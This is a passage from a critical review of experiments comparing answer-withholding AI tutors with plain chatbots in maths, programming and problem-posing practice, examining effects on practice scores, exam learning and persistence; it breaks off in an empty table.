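*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at one high school. The students were in grades nine to eleven, and the four 90-minute sessions, held in autumn 2023, covered about 15% of the term's maths. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

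In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered and solved at least one example on the board. Students then practised on problems set by teachers, and finally took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Practice and exam both counted towards their grades, so students had a reason to try in both.

The groups differed only in the practice part. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a plain chat with OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints. The school assigns most students to classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to groups. Their main analysis covers 839 students and excludes honours classes, which the school does not fill at random, and students who did not complete a survey.

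The 2024 working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes the model's instructions for one problem, finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The researchers gave GPT Base the problem and told it to tutor the student and to follow the student's instructions carefully. It usually gave the answer to students who asked for it.

The researchers told the model behind GPT Tutor to ask for the student's work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and to "in no circumstances provide the student with the full solution". They also gave it the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. For example, if a student had made no progress, the model was to ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student typed an answer, the model was to say whether it was right.

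On the exam, students then had to find the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. Every exam problem was similar to a practice problem, so the exam mostly tested whether students could use the same ideas with new numbers.

### 127% better at practice, no better on the exam

The table gives average scores out of 100. Each chatbot group's figure is the control group's average plus the effect Bastani and colleagues estimated after adjusting for students' previous grades, their teacher and who marked their work.

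| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base (plain chat) | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 64.5 | 31.7 |

During practice, GPT Base raised scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group. These percentages are relative to low average scores, so the 17% loss is 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 SD (interval 0.04 to 0.35). The loss on word puzzles was similar in size, but on those the group with guidance did worst.

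The GPT Tutor group scored 0.4 points below the control group, with an interval from about 0.11 SD worse to 0.08 SD better. An interval this narrow is much stronger evidence of a small effect than a non-significant result alone would be, and it makes a benefit large enough to justify buying everyone a laptop unlikely. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse* that he had expected GPT Tutor to beat the control group.

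The size of the loss with GPT Base depends somewhat on the analysis. Other versions of the adjusted model give a loss of between 4.1 and 6.9 points. The preregistered comparison of simple averages gives 3.5 points, a loss of 11% instead of 17%. It also puts the GPT Tutor group 2.8 points ahead of the GPT Base group on the exam (interval 0.5 to 5.2). That interval is probably too narrow, because the comparison appears to treat every exam paper as independent, even though each student took up to four exams and whole classes shared a teacher. The main model does account for similarities between students in the same class.

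The tutor group scored more than twice as much as the control group when practicing with GPT Tutor, but no more than the control group on an exam of closely matched problems, taken without help later in the same lesson. Much of the tutor group's practice score of 64.5 must therefore have come from GPT Tutor.

The instructions allowed a hint to include the student's next step, and more information if the student still struggled. The parallel-line problem has four steps, so a student could finish it after working out only one or two of them. This might explain why the hints helped so much in practice without teaching students anything extra, but the experiment did not vary how much the hints revealed.

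GPT Tutor also had a stronger control group to improve on than GPT-4o's word lists did, because that group had just watched a teacher solve an example and could consult books and notes.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base, the plain GPT-4 chat, "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51% of the time, used a wrong method in 42% of its answers, and made a calculation error in 8%. It therefore gave many students a wrong answer, while GPT Tutor had the right one in its instructions.

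This explains why students with hints did better *during practice* than students who could ask for the answer. The researchers estimated how each chatbot's effect varied with GPT Base's error rate on a problem. For a problem that GPT Base always got right, the estimated gain in practice was 36 points with GPT Base and 34 with GPT Tutor, so hints did not outperform correct answers. A current model would rarely make mistakes on school problems like these, so the 48% figure is out of date, and answers would probably now help more than hints during practice.

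If GPT Base's wrong answers had caused the loss on the exam by misleading students, the loss should have been larger on problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no significant evidence of this for errors of method, and conclude that the loss came mainly from students using the chatbot as a "crutch".

By their estimates, GPT Base's errors could explain more of the loss than that conclusion suggests. For a practice problem that GPT Base always got right, the estimated loss on the matching exam problem is 3.5 points. At its average error rates, the loss is about 5.5 points. About a third of the loss could therefore be due to mistakes and two thirds to something else, although neither part differs clearly from zero. The error rate also partly reflects the kind of problem. Even the GPT Tutor group, which had correct information throughout, seemed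 to do relatively worse on exam problems matching those where GPT Base had made errors of method.

On problems that GPT Base always got right, the GPT Tutor group's estimated exam score was 2.9 points above the control group's, so the two chatbot groups differed by about 6 points even when both chatbots had the right answer. This is the study's best evidence that accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference between them, but it doesn't show that withholding answers explains the rest. GPT Tutor also prompted students to show their work, gave feedback on whether they were right, and had information about which mistakes to expect. A third chatbot with the teachers' solutions and notes but no instruction to withhold anything would have separated these effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

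### "What is the answer?"

There is better evidence that students copied answers. Method errors and calculation errors in the solutions lowered the GPT Base group's practice scores by similar amounts. If students had been reading the solutions instead of copying them, they should have caught more calculation errors than method errors, since they know arithmetic better than new methods.

The students' messages are consistent with this. In the first session, 38% of the GPT Base group's opening messages just repeated the question, 29% asked for the answer, and 8% asked for help. By the fourth session, requests for the answer had risen to 36%. With GPT Tutor, the most common opening message in the fourth session was an attempted answer (24%), followed by a request for help solving the problem (22%). Students also exchanged more messages with GPT Tutor and spent about two minutes longer with it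 per session, on top of an average of 15.5 minutes.

The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so this difference in behaviour can be attributed to the chatbots' design. It is harder to show that copying caused the lower exam scores, because students chose whether to copy. But copying is a plausible and simple explanation, since a student who copies four answers has practised four fewer problems than one who works through them with a textbook.

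Students outside the experiment seem to have changed how they practise in a similar way. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths program. They compared word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with problems that students solve on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent learning to solve the word problems fell by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, and did not measurably change among fifth-graders. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto also report that students retained less. The records do not show who used a chatbot, but the differences by problem type and age are hard to explain without chatbot use.

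### Students could not tell

After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked students how much they had learned and how well they thought they had done. The GPT Base group did worse than the control group but rated its learning and exam performance about as highly. The GPT Tutor group did no better than the control group but thought it had done better, and it also rated the practice session as more useful.

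Students in both chatbot groups were willing to give up more exam time for AI help than the control group was, about two minutes more with GPT Base and nearly four with GPT Tutor. So GPT Tutor, which kept students from falling behind, was also the tool they overrated most. On word puzzles, people who received guidance did worse and felt worse. But in these maths lessons, a school that relied on student surveys would have concluded that GPT Tutor was a success and GPT Base was harmless.

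Practice scores alone could also have misled teachers. Both chatbots narrowed the spread of scores within a class during practice, which would normally suggest that weaker students were catching up, but the spread did not narrow significantly on the exam. The loss from GPT Base did not clearly depend on students' previous grades, so there is no good evidence that strong students avoided it.

The study covers one school and one subject, and the exam came straight after practice, so nobody knows whether the 5-point loss lasted a week. The tutor was also basic. Sungu describes it as "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" in a PsyPost interview, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026). Its published instructions for the problem about parallel lines even state that the lesson is about conditional propositions, presumably a leftover from another session.

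### Threads in Munich

The clearest comparison in programming comes from the Technical University of Munich, where Patrick Bassner and colleagues tested Iris, a tutor they had built for the university's courses. *An AI-driven virtual tutor for computer science education* describes four levels of help: pointing to the relevant lines of code, asking a guiding question, explaining the general strategy, and showing an example of a similar pattern. Before sending a reply, Iris checks that it doesn't reveal the solution.

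Students in an introductory course had 90 minutes to write a program that adds up numbers using several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. One group had Iris and another had ChatGPT, which could give complete answers. The control group used ordinary web resources. Iris' *Study Results*, a page by the tutor's developers, reports these averages:

| | Web resources | Iris | ChatGPT |
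|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 96 | 91 | 88 |
| Exercise score | 29.9% | 57.5% | 71.8% |
| Frustration | 4.09 | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 2.42 | 2.82 | 2.64 |

Iris raised exercise scores by 0.76 SD and ChatGPT raised them by 1.10 SD. ChatGPT users also outscored Iris users by 0.38 SD (p = 0.031). This order is usual when the answers are good, but it was reversed in Turkey. ChatGPT users' scores clustered near the top and the control group's near the bottom, while Iris users' scores covered the whole range.

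None of this appeared in the tests of learning. All three groups knew more about the topic after the exercise than before, but they did not differ significantly from one another in this respect (p = 0.311) or in how well they understood code (p = 0.136). TUM's researchers reasonably conclude that AI improved performance without improving learning.

The Munich experiment does not show that the three kinds of practice were equally good. With about 90 students in each group, the confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends roughly 0.3 SD on either side of the estimate. The loss in Turkey was about 0.2 SD, so the Munich experiment could easily have missed a loss of the same size among its ChatGPT users. The two experiments are compatible, and the larger one is more informative about small effects.

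Quality filters cut the Munich sample from 452 participants to 275. If the filters removed different kinds of students from each group, such as those who gave up without AI, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. The experiment had no later test of retention or transfer.

### Was it a comfort trap?

Both kinds of AI made the exercise less frustrating by more than 0.8 SD, with almost no difference between them. So withholding the solution did not make the work noticeably more frustrating than giving it, at least over 90 minutes.

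TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) states that only the tutor, Iris, increased intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task for its own sake. Compared with web resources, the increase was significant with Iris (0.55 SD, p < 0.001) but not with ChatGPT (0.32 SD, p = 0.076). However, the difference between Iris and ChatGPT was not significant either (0.25 SD, p = 0.234). These results suggest that Iris may be better for motivation, but they aren't enough to conclude that hints motivate students and answers do not.

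Students found ChatGPT easier to use than Iris (4.36 against 3.97) and more helpful in resolving problems with the exercise (4.08 against 3.49). The researchers call this a "comfort trap", in which students prefer the tool that makes them think less. TUM goes further and says the feeling of smooth progress hides "less learning". But the tests detected no difference in learning, and students who preferred ChatGPT had finished more of the exercise than the others, so their preference was reasonable on that evidence.

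Iris also had advantages unrelated to withholding. It had access to the exercise, the student's code, the automated test results and the course materials, whereas ChatGPT users had to paste in any context themselves. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 33 students, students valued this access to context most. Some wanted more explicit hints, while others liked that Iris withheld answers. That experiment found no significant differences in learning, speed or accuracy, but it was far too small to rule out such differences.

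Another programming experiment did find that people learned less with an ordinary assistant. According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found that people who coded with AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 65% for people who coded without it. The AI users were not significantly faster. Those who handed over the whole task finished first and scored 39%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so that score may partly reflect differences between people who delegate and people who don't. The experiment also had no group whose assistant withheld answers. Still, the 15-point gap makes it harder to conclude from Munich's result that ordinary AI use is harmless for programmers.

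### A coding coach and a set of rules

Two smaller studies are sometimes relevant to tutoring design but cannot show the effect of withholding answers. *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?* (Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues, Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence conference, 2026) tested LeetCoach, a programming assistant that uses cognitive forcing, a design that makes people slow down and think before they get help. The researchers instructed the model never to provide a full solution, even on request, and to ask questions such as which data structure might help.

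Nineteen students worked on one problem alone, a slightly harder one with LeetCoach, and a third alone, all within about 40 minutes. The nine novices passed more of the automated tests on the third problem than on the first, and nearly matched the ten advanced students.

The study was not randomised and had no comparison group. Everyone received the same help, so the novices may have improved because they were solving their third problem on the same topic. No expert had checked that the first and last problems were equally hard. Tran-Le and colleagues acknowledge these limits and report that the gains were not statistically significant. Their discussion still refers to "durable learning", but a test ten minutes later could not have shown that, even with a control group.

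They also cite a more promising approach, "lead-and-reveal", in which the assistant hides a piece of code, asks the learner how the algorithm should proceed, and then shows each line. A 2025 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that techniques of this kind improved transfer to similar tasks. The learner still sees the solution in the end, as in Kapur's experiments with standard deviation.

*Beyond Access*, a study of undergraduates learning statistics in Tehran, was not randomised either. The researchers balanced its three groups by hand, using scores from the first week. Both AI groups used the same model on the same platform, and it did not withhold anything, so guided students could have asked for the full solution. They differed from the other AI group only in receiving training and weekly reminders about how to use the model, such as asking for reasoning instead of answers and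 requesting one hint at a time.

The training changed behaviour. Guided students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules in their chats, compared with 2.4 for students with unrestricted access (p = 0.025). But for the quiz comparison, the researchers moved two guided students who had used the model like unguided ones into the unrestricted group, and moved two unrestricted students who had used it like guided ones into the guided group. The guided group's 23-point advantage on the last quiz over students who did not use AI at all therefore partly reflects some students' own choice to use it well. The analysis included only 37 students, with 12 or 13 in each group.

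On the final exam, two weeks after that quiz, the guided group averaged 70, and the other two groups both averaged 56. These differences could be due to chance. Still, unrestricted access did no visible harm. Students had to write their answers by hand, which made copying slower. They also had less reason to copy than the students in Turkey, because participation was voluntary and did not affect their grades.

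If these results are right, teaching students to ask for hints might work as well as building a chatbot that withholds answers. None of these studies compared the two directly.

### Hints inside a practice system

Students using GPT Tutor got help only when they asked for it and decided for themselves when they had practised enough. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, including Sungu, have since studied AI tutoring within mastery practice, where students work on a skill until they get three problems in a row right. Mastery practice helped more students reach that target but did not by itself improve their scores on a delayed test.

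The most encouraging delayed results came when the researchers built AI tutoring into the mastery system. The gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material students had practised, so they are weak evidence of learning and even weaker evidence of transfer. However, the test was delayed, whereas the exam in Turkey was immediate. The researchers suggest that an AI tutor's value depends on whether the system around it helps students learn from their mistakes.

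## Does Socratic questioning after a mistake teach more than showing the answer?

Socratic questioning after a mistake probably teaches adult beginners somewhat more than showing them the correct answer, at least on a test taken minutes later. The best evidence is an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which 400 adults practised writing equations about fences. But the questioning took nearly twice as long as the other kinds of feedback, and the experiment did not test whether more practice problems would have been a better use of that time.

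In the Turkish maths lessons, GPT Tutor responded only when students asked for help, whereas the tutor in the fence experiment started a conversation after every attempt.

### Three problems about fences

Asher and colleagues recruited US adults through Prolific. They first asked each person for an equation describing a rectangular enclosure with a river on one side and 200 feet of fencing along the other three. One correct answer is x + 2y = 200. The 470 people who got it right received $1 and left, because the researchers wanted people who could not yet write such an equation. They also excluded ten people whose typing suggested that they had used AI, and five who finished in under six minutes.

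The remaining 400 did three practice problems. One had a gate in the fence, one had internal fences dividing a yard, and one had two kinds of fencing at different prices. For each problem, people drew a sketch and typed an equation, and then got one of four kinds of feedback, depending on their randomly assigned group:

- **Correct answer:** whether their equation was right, and the correct equation.
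- **Generic explanation:** the same, plus a diagram and a prewritten account of why the equation is correct.
- **Personalised explanation:** all of the above, plus two or three sentences about their own error, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.
- **Socratic tutoring:** a chat with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which asked questions and withheld the answer for its first six replies.

If someone still had no correct equation after six replies, the tutor stated and explained it. If they found it earlier, the tutor confirmed it and briefly explained why it was right. The Socratic group therefore got much the same information as the others, but usually after more attempts. The experiment tests the effect of delaying the answer, and provides little evidence about a tutor that never gives it.

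### The gate at the dog daycare

In the gate problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side of length x has a 10-foot gate. The perimeter is 2x + 2y, and the gate's 10 feet need no fencing, so 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

The paper includes one participant's whole conversation. The participant began with x + 2y = 500, which leaves out an entire side. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant correctly answered 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how a 10-foot gate would change the amount of fencing.

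The participant went back to x + 2y = 500 and explained that they had removed one x because "we don't need that side". The reply showed that they had mistaken the gate for a missing side, perhaps because the river problem a few minutes earlier had one.

The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it, and how to write the length of that side with only the opening subtracted. The participant answered 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The tutor confirmed this, and the diagram of the yard appeared.

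Someone in the correct-answer group who made the same error would have seen x + 2y = 500 marked wrong beside the correct equation and had to work out alone why the second x belonged there. A personalised explanation could have included this, but the model had to infer from the equation why the participant had made the error, whereas the Socratic tutor got the participant to state the reason.

In its last question, however, the tutor told the participant to subtract 10 feet from one side, which left only the algebra. Asher and colleagues rightly count this as an error the participant resolved, but the participant had a lot of help.

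### Better on the practised skills

The Socratic group made 206 errors on their first attempts and corrected 131 of them (64%) during the chats. Of the 91 people who made at least one error, 89% corrected at least one.

Everyone then filled in a questionnaire and took a five-question test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as a fence with two gates. The fourth, about a garden against a brick wall, was almost the same as the river problem, which the practice had not covered. The fifth, a challenge question, combined missing sides, a gate and two prices. People could earn partial credit on every question.

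| Feedback | Minutes of practice | Practised skills | Brick wall | Challenge | Frustration (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6.8 | 41% | 66% | 46% | 3.13 |
| Generic explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 64% | 41% | 3.23 |
| Personalised explanation | 7.3 | 42% | 60% | 36% | 3.05 |
| Socratic tutoring | 13.3 | 54% | 66% | 42% | 2.53 |

On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 0.24 SD higher than the average of the two explanation groups (p = 0.048). It had no clear advantage on the brick-wall question or the challenge.

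Asher and colleagues preregistered their predictions that Socratic tutoring would take much longer than explanations, teach no more, and feel more draining and effortful. Only the prediction about time was right. People found Socratic tutoring less frustrating than explanations (by 0.39 SD), less draining and effortful (by 0.38 SD), and more interesting. The reduction in how draining and effortful it felt was larger among people who had done worse on the river problem, although the researchers had worried that questions would frustrate those people.

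Researchers who expect no effect are unlikely to have steered the analysis towards one. Still, a p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence, and the interval runs from almost zero to 0.48 SD. The researchers also analysed the practised skills, the brick wall and the challenge separately, and correcting for three comparisons would raise the p-value well above the usual threshold.

### Against the answer alone

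The 0.24 SD result compares questions with explanations. It doesn't compare questions with showing only the correct answer, which is the comparison that matters most for deciding whether to withhold an answer. The other planned comparison is between the group that saw only the correct answer and the remaining three groups combined, so it doesn't isolate the effect of Socratic tutoring either.

The averages and standard deviations in the paper's supplement are enough to estimate the missing comparison. On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 54% and the correct-answer group 41%, a difference of about 0.35 SD (interval roughly 0.1 to 0.6, p ≈ 0.01). This is stronger evidence than the planned comparison provides, but the analysis was not preregistered.

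The advantage over the generic explanation is smaller, at 6 percentage points, or about 0.17 SD (interval about −0.1 to 0.4). Much of the published 0.24 SD therefore comes from the personalised group's low score. That score is odd, because the personalised group saw everything the generic group saw and more. The extra text may have distracted them, as Asher and colleagues suggest, but the 6-point gap between the two explanation groups could easily be due to chance. If the personalised group scored low by chance, the 0.24 SD is a little too high.

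The Socratic group's advantage over the correct-answer group also does not extend to the whole test. The two groups tied on the brick-wall question, and the correct-answer group did slightly better on the challenge. Across all 16 available points, the Socratic group scored 53% and the correct-answer group 47%. With 100 people per group, this difference of about 0.2 SD is too small to distinguish from chance.

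So the questions seem to have taught people to handle gates, dividers and prices, including in forms they had not seen before, but there is no sign that the questions taught them to set up equations in general.

In the same comparison, the Socratic group reported less frustration than the correct-answer group, by nearly 0.4 SD (p ≈ 0.007), while the difference in perceived cost was smaller and less certain. Elsewhere in the experiment, ratings were a poor guide to learning. People who got personalised explanations rated their feedback as more helpful than people who saw only the answer (4.77 against 4.18 out of 6), yet the two groups scored within a point of each other on the practised skills.

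### What else could people do with six minutes?

The correct-answer group took about 2.3 minutes per problem. The Socratic group spent 6.4 minutes longer in practice, enough time for the correct-answer group to do nearly three more problems, which would amount to repeating the whole practice session with new numbers.

A second set of three problems would have had to raise the correct-answer group's score on the practised skills by 13 points to match the Socratic group, which is plausible. The correct-answer group's scores on the missing-side question rose from 15% on the river problem to 66% on the brick wall, after only three problems and no explanation. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, since the researchers had selected people who got the river problem wrong, and some of them had surely just been careless. But if three problems and their answers caused even half of the rise,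 another three could have raised scores a lot.

Asher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They predict that questioning would still teach more in equal time for people with many gaps in their knowledge, because a generic explanation might overwhelm them.

An older classroom experiment gives this prediction some support. In *To Tutor or Not to Tutor*, Razzaq and Heffernan gave 88 eighth-graders 20 minutes on each of two algebra topics. When pupils made an error or asked for help, the software took them through the problem with prewritten questions on one topic and showed them a worked solution on the other. Pupils worked faster with solutions. On writing algebraic expressions, which is close to the fence task, they did an average of 16.6 problems with solutions and 11.6 with questions.

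Pupils who were good at maths learned more from the solutions and the additional problems. Weaker pupils learned slightly more from the questions, despite doing fewer problems. Asher and colleagues would expect this pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. The analysis covers 54 pupils, and chance could well have produced the difference between stronger and weaker pupils (p = 0.17).

Razzaq and Heffernan report a much clearer difference on the hardest question, which asked for the speed of a runner who finishes a 26-mile marathon x minutes faster than her usual 208 minutes. The answer is 26/(208 − x). They give a p-value of 0.006, but the test statistic printed next to it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5, so one of the two must be a misprint.

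All the adults in the fence experiment had failed the screening question, so they were probably more like the weaker pupils. A reasonable guess is that questions would teach them at least as much as showing the answer would in the same amount of time. For people who can nearly do the problem already, showing the solution and moving on seems better.

Another weakness is that the test came straight after the questionnaire, so the results don't show whether anyone could still write the equation for a gate a week later. After a delay, people may remember an equation they worked out better than one they read, as in the generation effect, or a lead this small may fade.

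### Mistakes that end in success

Asher and colleagues explain their results with what they call a mastery-experience account of tutoring. In this account, a person attempts a problem that is hard but within reach, makes an error, gets feedback on it, and tries again until they succeed.

They expect Socratic questioning to help in two ways. The first is extra practice, because each question from the tutor is a small problem with its own feedback. The participant with the gate wrote four equations, while someone in the correct-answer group wrote one. The second is motivation. People can take an unresolved error as proof that they are bad at maths, whereas correcting it shows them that they can do it. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this belief in one's own ability self-efficacy, and argued that it sustains later effort.

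The account also predicts that questioning will add little on problems people can solve alone, and will not help people who are too far behind to answer even the smaller questions. Beginners may have done well here because they fell between these two groups, although cognitive load theory favours showing beginners the steps. The participant with the gate could not write the whole equation but knew the perimeter of a rectangle, so the tutor could build on that.

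To check the account, Asher and colleagues compared people within the Socratic group. Among those with the same number of correct first attempts, each additional error resolved with the tutor was associated with a score 0.41 SD higher on the practised skills, 0.43 SD less frustration and 0.45 SD more interest in the session. Each additional correct first attempt was associated with a larger difference in scores (0.70 SD) but similar differences in frustration and interest.

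These correlations fit the account but are weak evidence about causes. Someone who can fix an equation after one question already understood more than someone who can't fix it after six, and would probably have scored higher on the test whatever feedback they received. The link with frustration also has a simple explanation. A person who never resolved an error may have been wrong half a dozen times in a row on the same problem, which is frustrating whether or not it affects their self-efficacy.

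The Socratic condition also combined another try, smaller questions, comments on people's own reasoning and a friendly tone. The tutor told the participant who had left out a side of the yard that they were "off to a great start", while the other groups simply learned that they were wrong. Encouragement alone might account for some of the difference in frustration.

A cheaper program could test part of this by marking an equation wrong and asking for another, with no Socratic questions. If people learned as much from that, the benefit would come from the second attempt, and a language model would be unnecessary. Asher and colleagues also suggest writing the smaller questions in advance for common errors. Their tutor cost about 12 cents per person, which is cheap for one study but adds up across millions of students.

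Another try may also discourage people from continuing when they aren't paid to finish. *When the Finish Line Moves* compares students who got an additional practice problem after an error with students given the same assignments by teachers who did not use that feature. The first group did better on the next problem but were less likely to finish the assignment. The suggested explanation is that the extra work moves the end of the assignment further away just when students thought they were getting closer to it. Teachers who use the feature may differ from those who don't, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the risk is realistic. The fence experiment may not have revealed it, because people had to finish to collect their $4.

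### A conversation or a written hint

A trial in five UK secondary schools suggests that withholding the answer is not enough and that the conversation itself matters. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi, an online maths platform with multiple-choice questions. When pupils got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 received a prewritten hint about the misunderstanding behind their chosen option, and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. The tutor in each chat was either a qualified teacher or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A teacher approved or rewrote every message from LearnLM.

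The researchers told LearnLM to use Socratic questions and not to reveal the answer. The prewritten hints were also meant to make pupils reflect, so the trial compares two forms of guidance, and no group saw the solution.

On their second try at the same question, pupils were right 93.0% of the time after a chat with LearnLM, 91.2% after a chat with a teacher and 65.4% after a hint. With one wrong option eliminated, guessing would give 33%. The chat scores are still assisted in a sense, because those pupils had just spent several minutes discussing the question with a tutor.

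The first question of the next unit is a better test, since pupils answered it before getting any help with it. They answered correctly 66.2% of the time after help from LearnLM, 60.7% after help from a teacher and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's 10-point advantage over hints is encouraging, particularly because the next unit covered a new topic that built on the last.

The researchers are over 99.9% certain that LearnLM did better than hints, which seems too confident. The interval for the hint group runs only from 54.2% to 58.2%. An interval that narrow would normally require about 2,400 independent answers, but the answers came from 91 pupils, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. LearnLM's advantage over teachers was already uncertain, with an interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

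Teachers in the trial could also stop the questioning when it went on too long. They changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, and 44% of those changes adjusted the pace of the conversation. One teacher described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to move on while LearnLM was still asking them to explain it. The 66.2% is therefore the result for a Socratic tutor whose messages were edited by teachers. The tutor in the fence experiment had no human editor, but it was instructed to stop asking questions once the equation was right.

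### Two questions or two rewrites

A tutor can hold back the correct answer to a fence equation or a multiple-choice question. In open-ended work, the closest thing to an answer is a finished improvement to what the person has written. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2027), in *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, compared the two kinds of help in an experiment where 20 graduate students in computing made up maths problems instead of solving them.

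The students worked from two short scenarios. In one, nine friends at a party all shake hands. In the other, a coffee-shop worker has to give change using only half-dollars, dimes and pennies. Students wrote a problem based on the scenario, read feedback from GPT-4o and revised the problem. They did this three times for each scenario. The feedback was two guiding questions for one scenario and two ready-made alternative versions of the student's problem for the other.

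Students' problems improved by an average of 1.95 points on an 8-point quality scale when they saw ready-made versions, and by 0.72 points when they saw questions. Revising took about twice as long with questions. Ready-made versions had a clear advantage in structure and novelty, but not in accuracy or in how much thinking the problems required.

It is unsurprising that the ready-made versions did better, since a student who copied one got credit for GPT-4o's wording. Some students also misunderstood the guiding questions and thought they were supposed to solve their problem instead of improving it.

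Sharmin and colleagues did not test how well students wrote problems alone afterwards, and they say that their results do not establish a difference in learning. One student told them that ready-made versions were "easier to act on" but that questions "made me think more". That may be true, but the experiment did not measure whether the extra thinking helped.

The students' first drafts might offer some evidence. In the second and third rounds, students drafted a new problem after one or two sets of feedback and before receiving the next. If guiding questions teach people to write better problems, these drafts should improve from round to round, and by more than the drafts of students who had been reading GPT-4o's versions. With 20 students, only a large difference would be detectable.

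## Does withholding answers make people less reliant and more persistent?

Withholding answers seems to keep people working in at least one setting. In chess clubs, students who could not ask for the best move played more training games and learned more than students who could. But no experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hints and then measured how long they persisted without help. The claim that hints make people more persistent comes mostly from a study in which people chose between hints and answers.

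Reliance is how much a person lets the assistant do the work instead of thinking for themselves. Persistence is continuing to work on a problem instead of skipping it or giving up. To measure persistence, Liu and colleagues gave participants a button to skip any problem and counted how often they pressed it.

### Fractions with GPT-5, then without

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, US adults did 12 fraction problems, starting with 3/5 + 1/4 and ending with three-step calculations. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution just by typing "answer?". Both groups then did three more problems without the assistant. The AI group knew that it would be unavailable for some problems, but not when.

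The second experiment repeated this with a short pretest. The third used practice reading questions for the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with five in the assisted phase and three in the unassisted test.

| Unassisted test | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
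| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The people who had used GPT-5 solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They skipped significantly more in the first and third, but not in the second (p = 0.24).

The first experiment has a flaw that could account for its 17-point gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass that threshold by copying its answers. These exclusions, along with a few for failing an attention check, removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If none of the excluded people would have solved any test problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but the true gap is surely smaller than the reported one.

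Liu and colleagues point out this problem, and the pretest in their second experiment fixed it. The loss in that experiment was 6 points, or 0.20 SD (interval 0.03 to 0.36), about the same as the loss among Turkish students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice. The control group had already tried to solve it, while many people in the AI group had probably copied the answer, so part of the gap may reflect memory of that problem.

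Skipped problems counted as wrong, so a lower score could mean that people had become worse at fractions or had just stopped trying. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted and the control group about 83%. Skipping therefore explains some of the 6-point gap but probably not all of it.

The reading experiment has the clearest result on skipping, although the numbers are small. Its percentages correspond to about 20 skipped questions in the AI group and two or three in the control group. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

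### Giving up, or not bothering?

Liu and colleagues regard skipping as a clear measure of motivation and persistence, because wrong answers carried no penalty. Glessmer (2026) doubts this in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, a blog post on teaching. Participants earned about $3 however long they took, so they had good reason to be quick. Someone who suddenly loses an assistant after a dozen questions may see no point in doing fractions by hand for the same money.

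Both groups were paid the same, so pay alone cannot explain the difference between them. But it does affect how to interpret the difference, which may reflect unwillingness to do tedious work for a stranger rather than a lasting loss of persistence. The first is a much smaller concern, and a test that starts as soon as the assistant is removed cannot distinguish the two.

The two groups in the second experiment also got different instructions. The control group was told to use pen and paper and take their time. The AI group was told to use the AI, and got no such advice about the problems they would do alone. Some of the control group's extra effort may have come from following instructions.

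Liu and colleagues suggest two ways AI could reduce persistence, though the experiments test neither. Getting answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slow. People who never struggle through a problem may also not find out what they are capable of.

### The people who asked for hints

The table splits the AI group in the second experiment by how people said they had used the assistant.

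| Use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Solved in test | Skipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|
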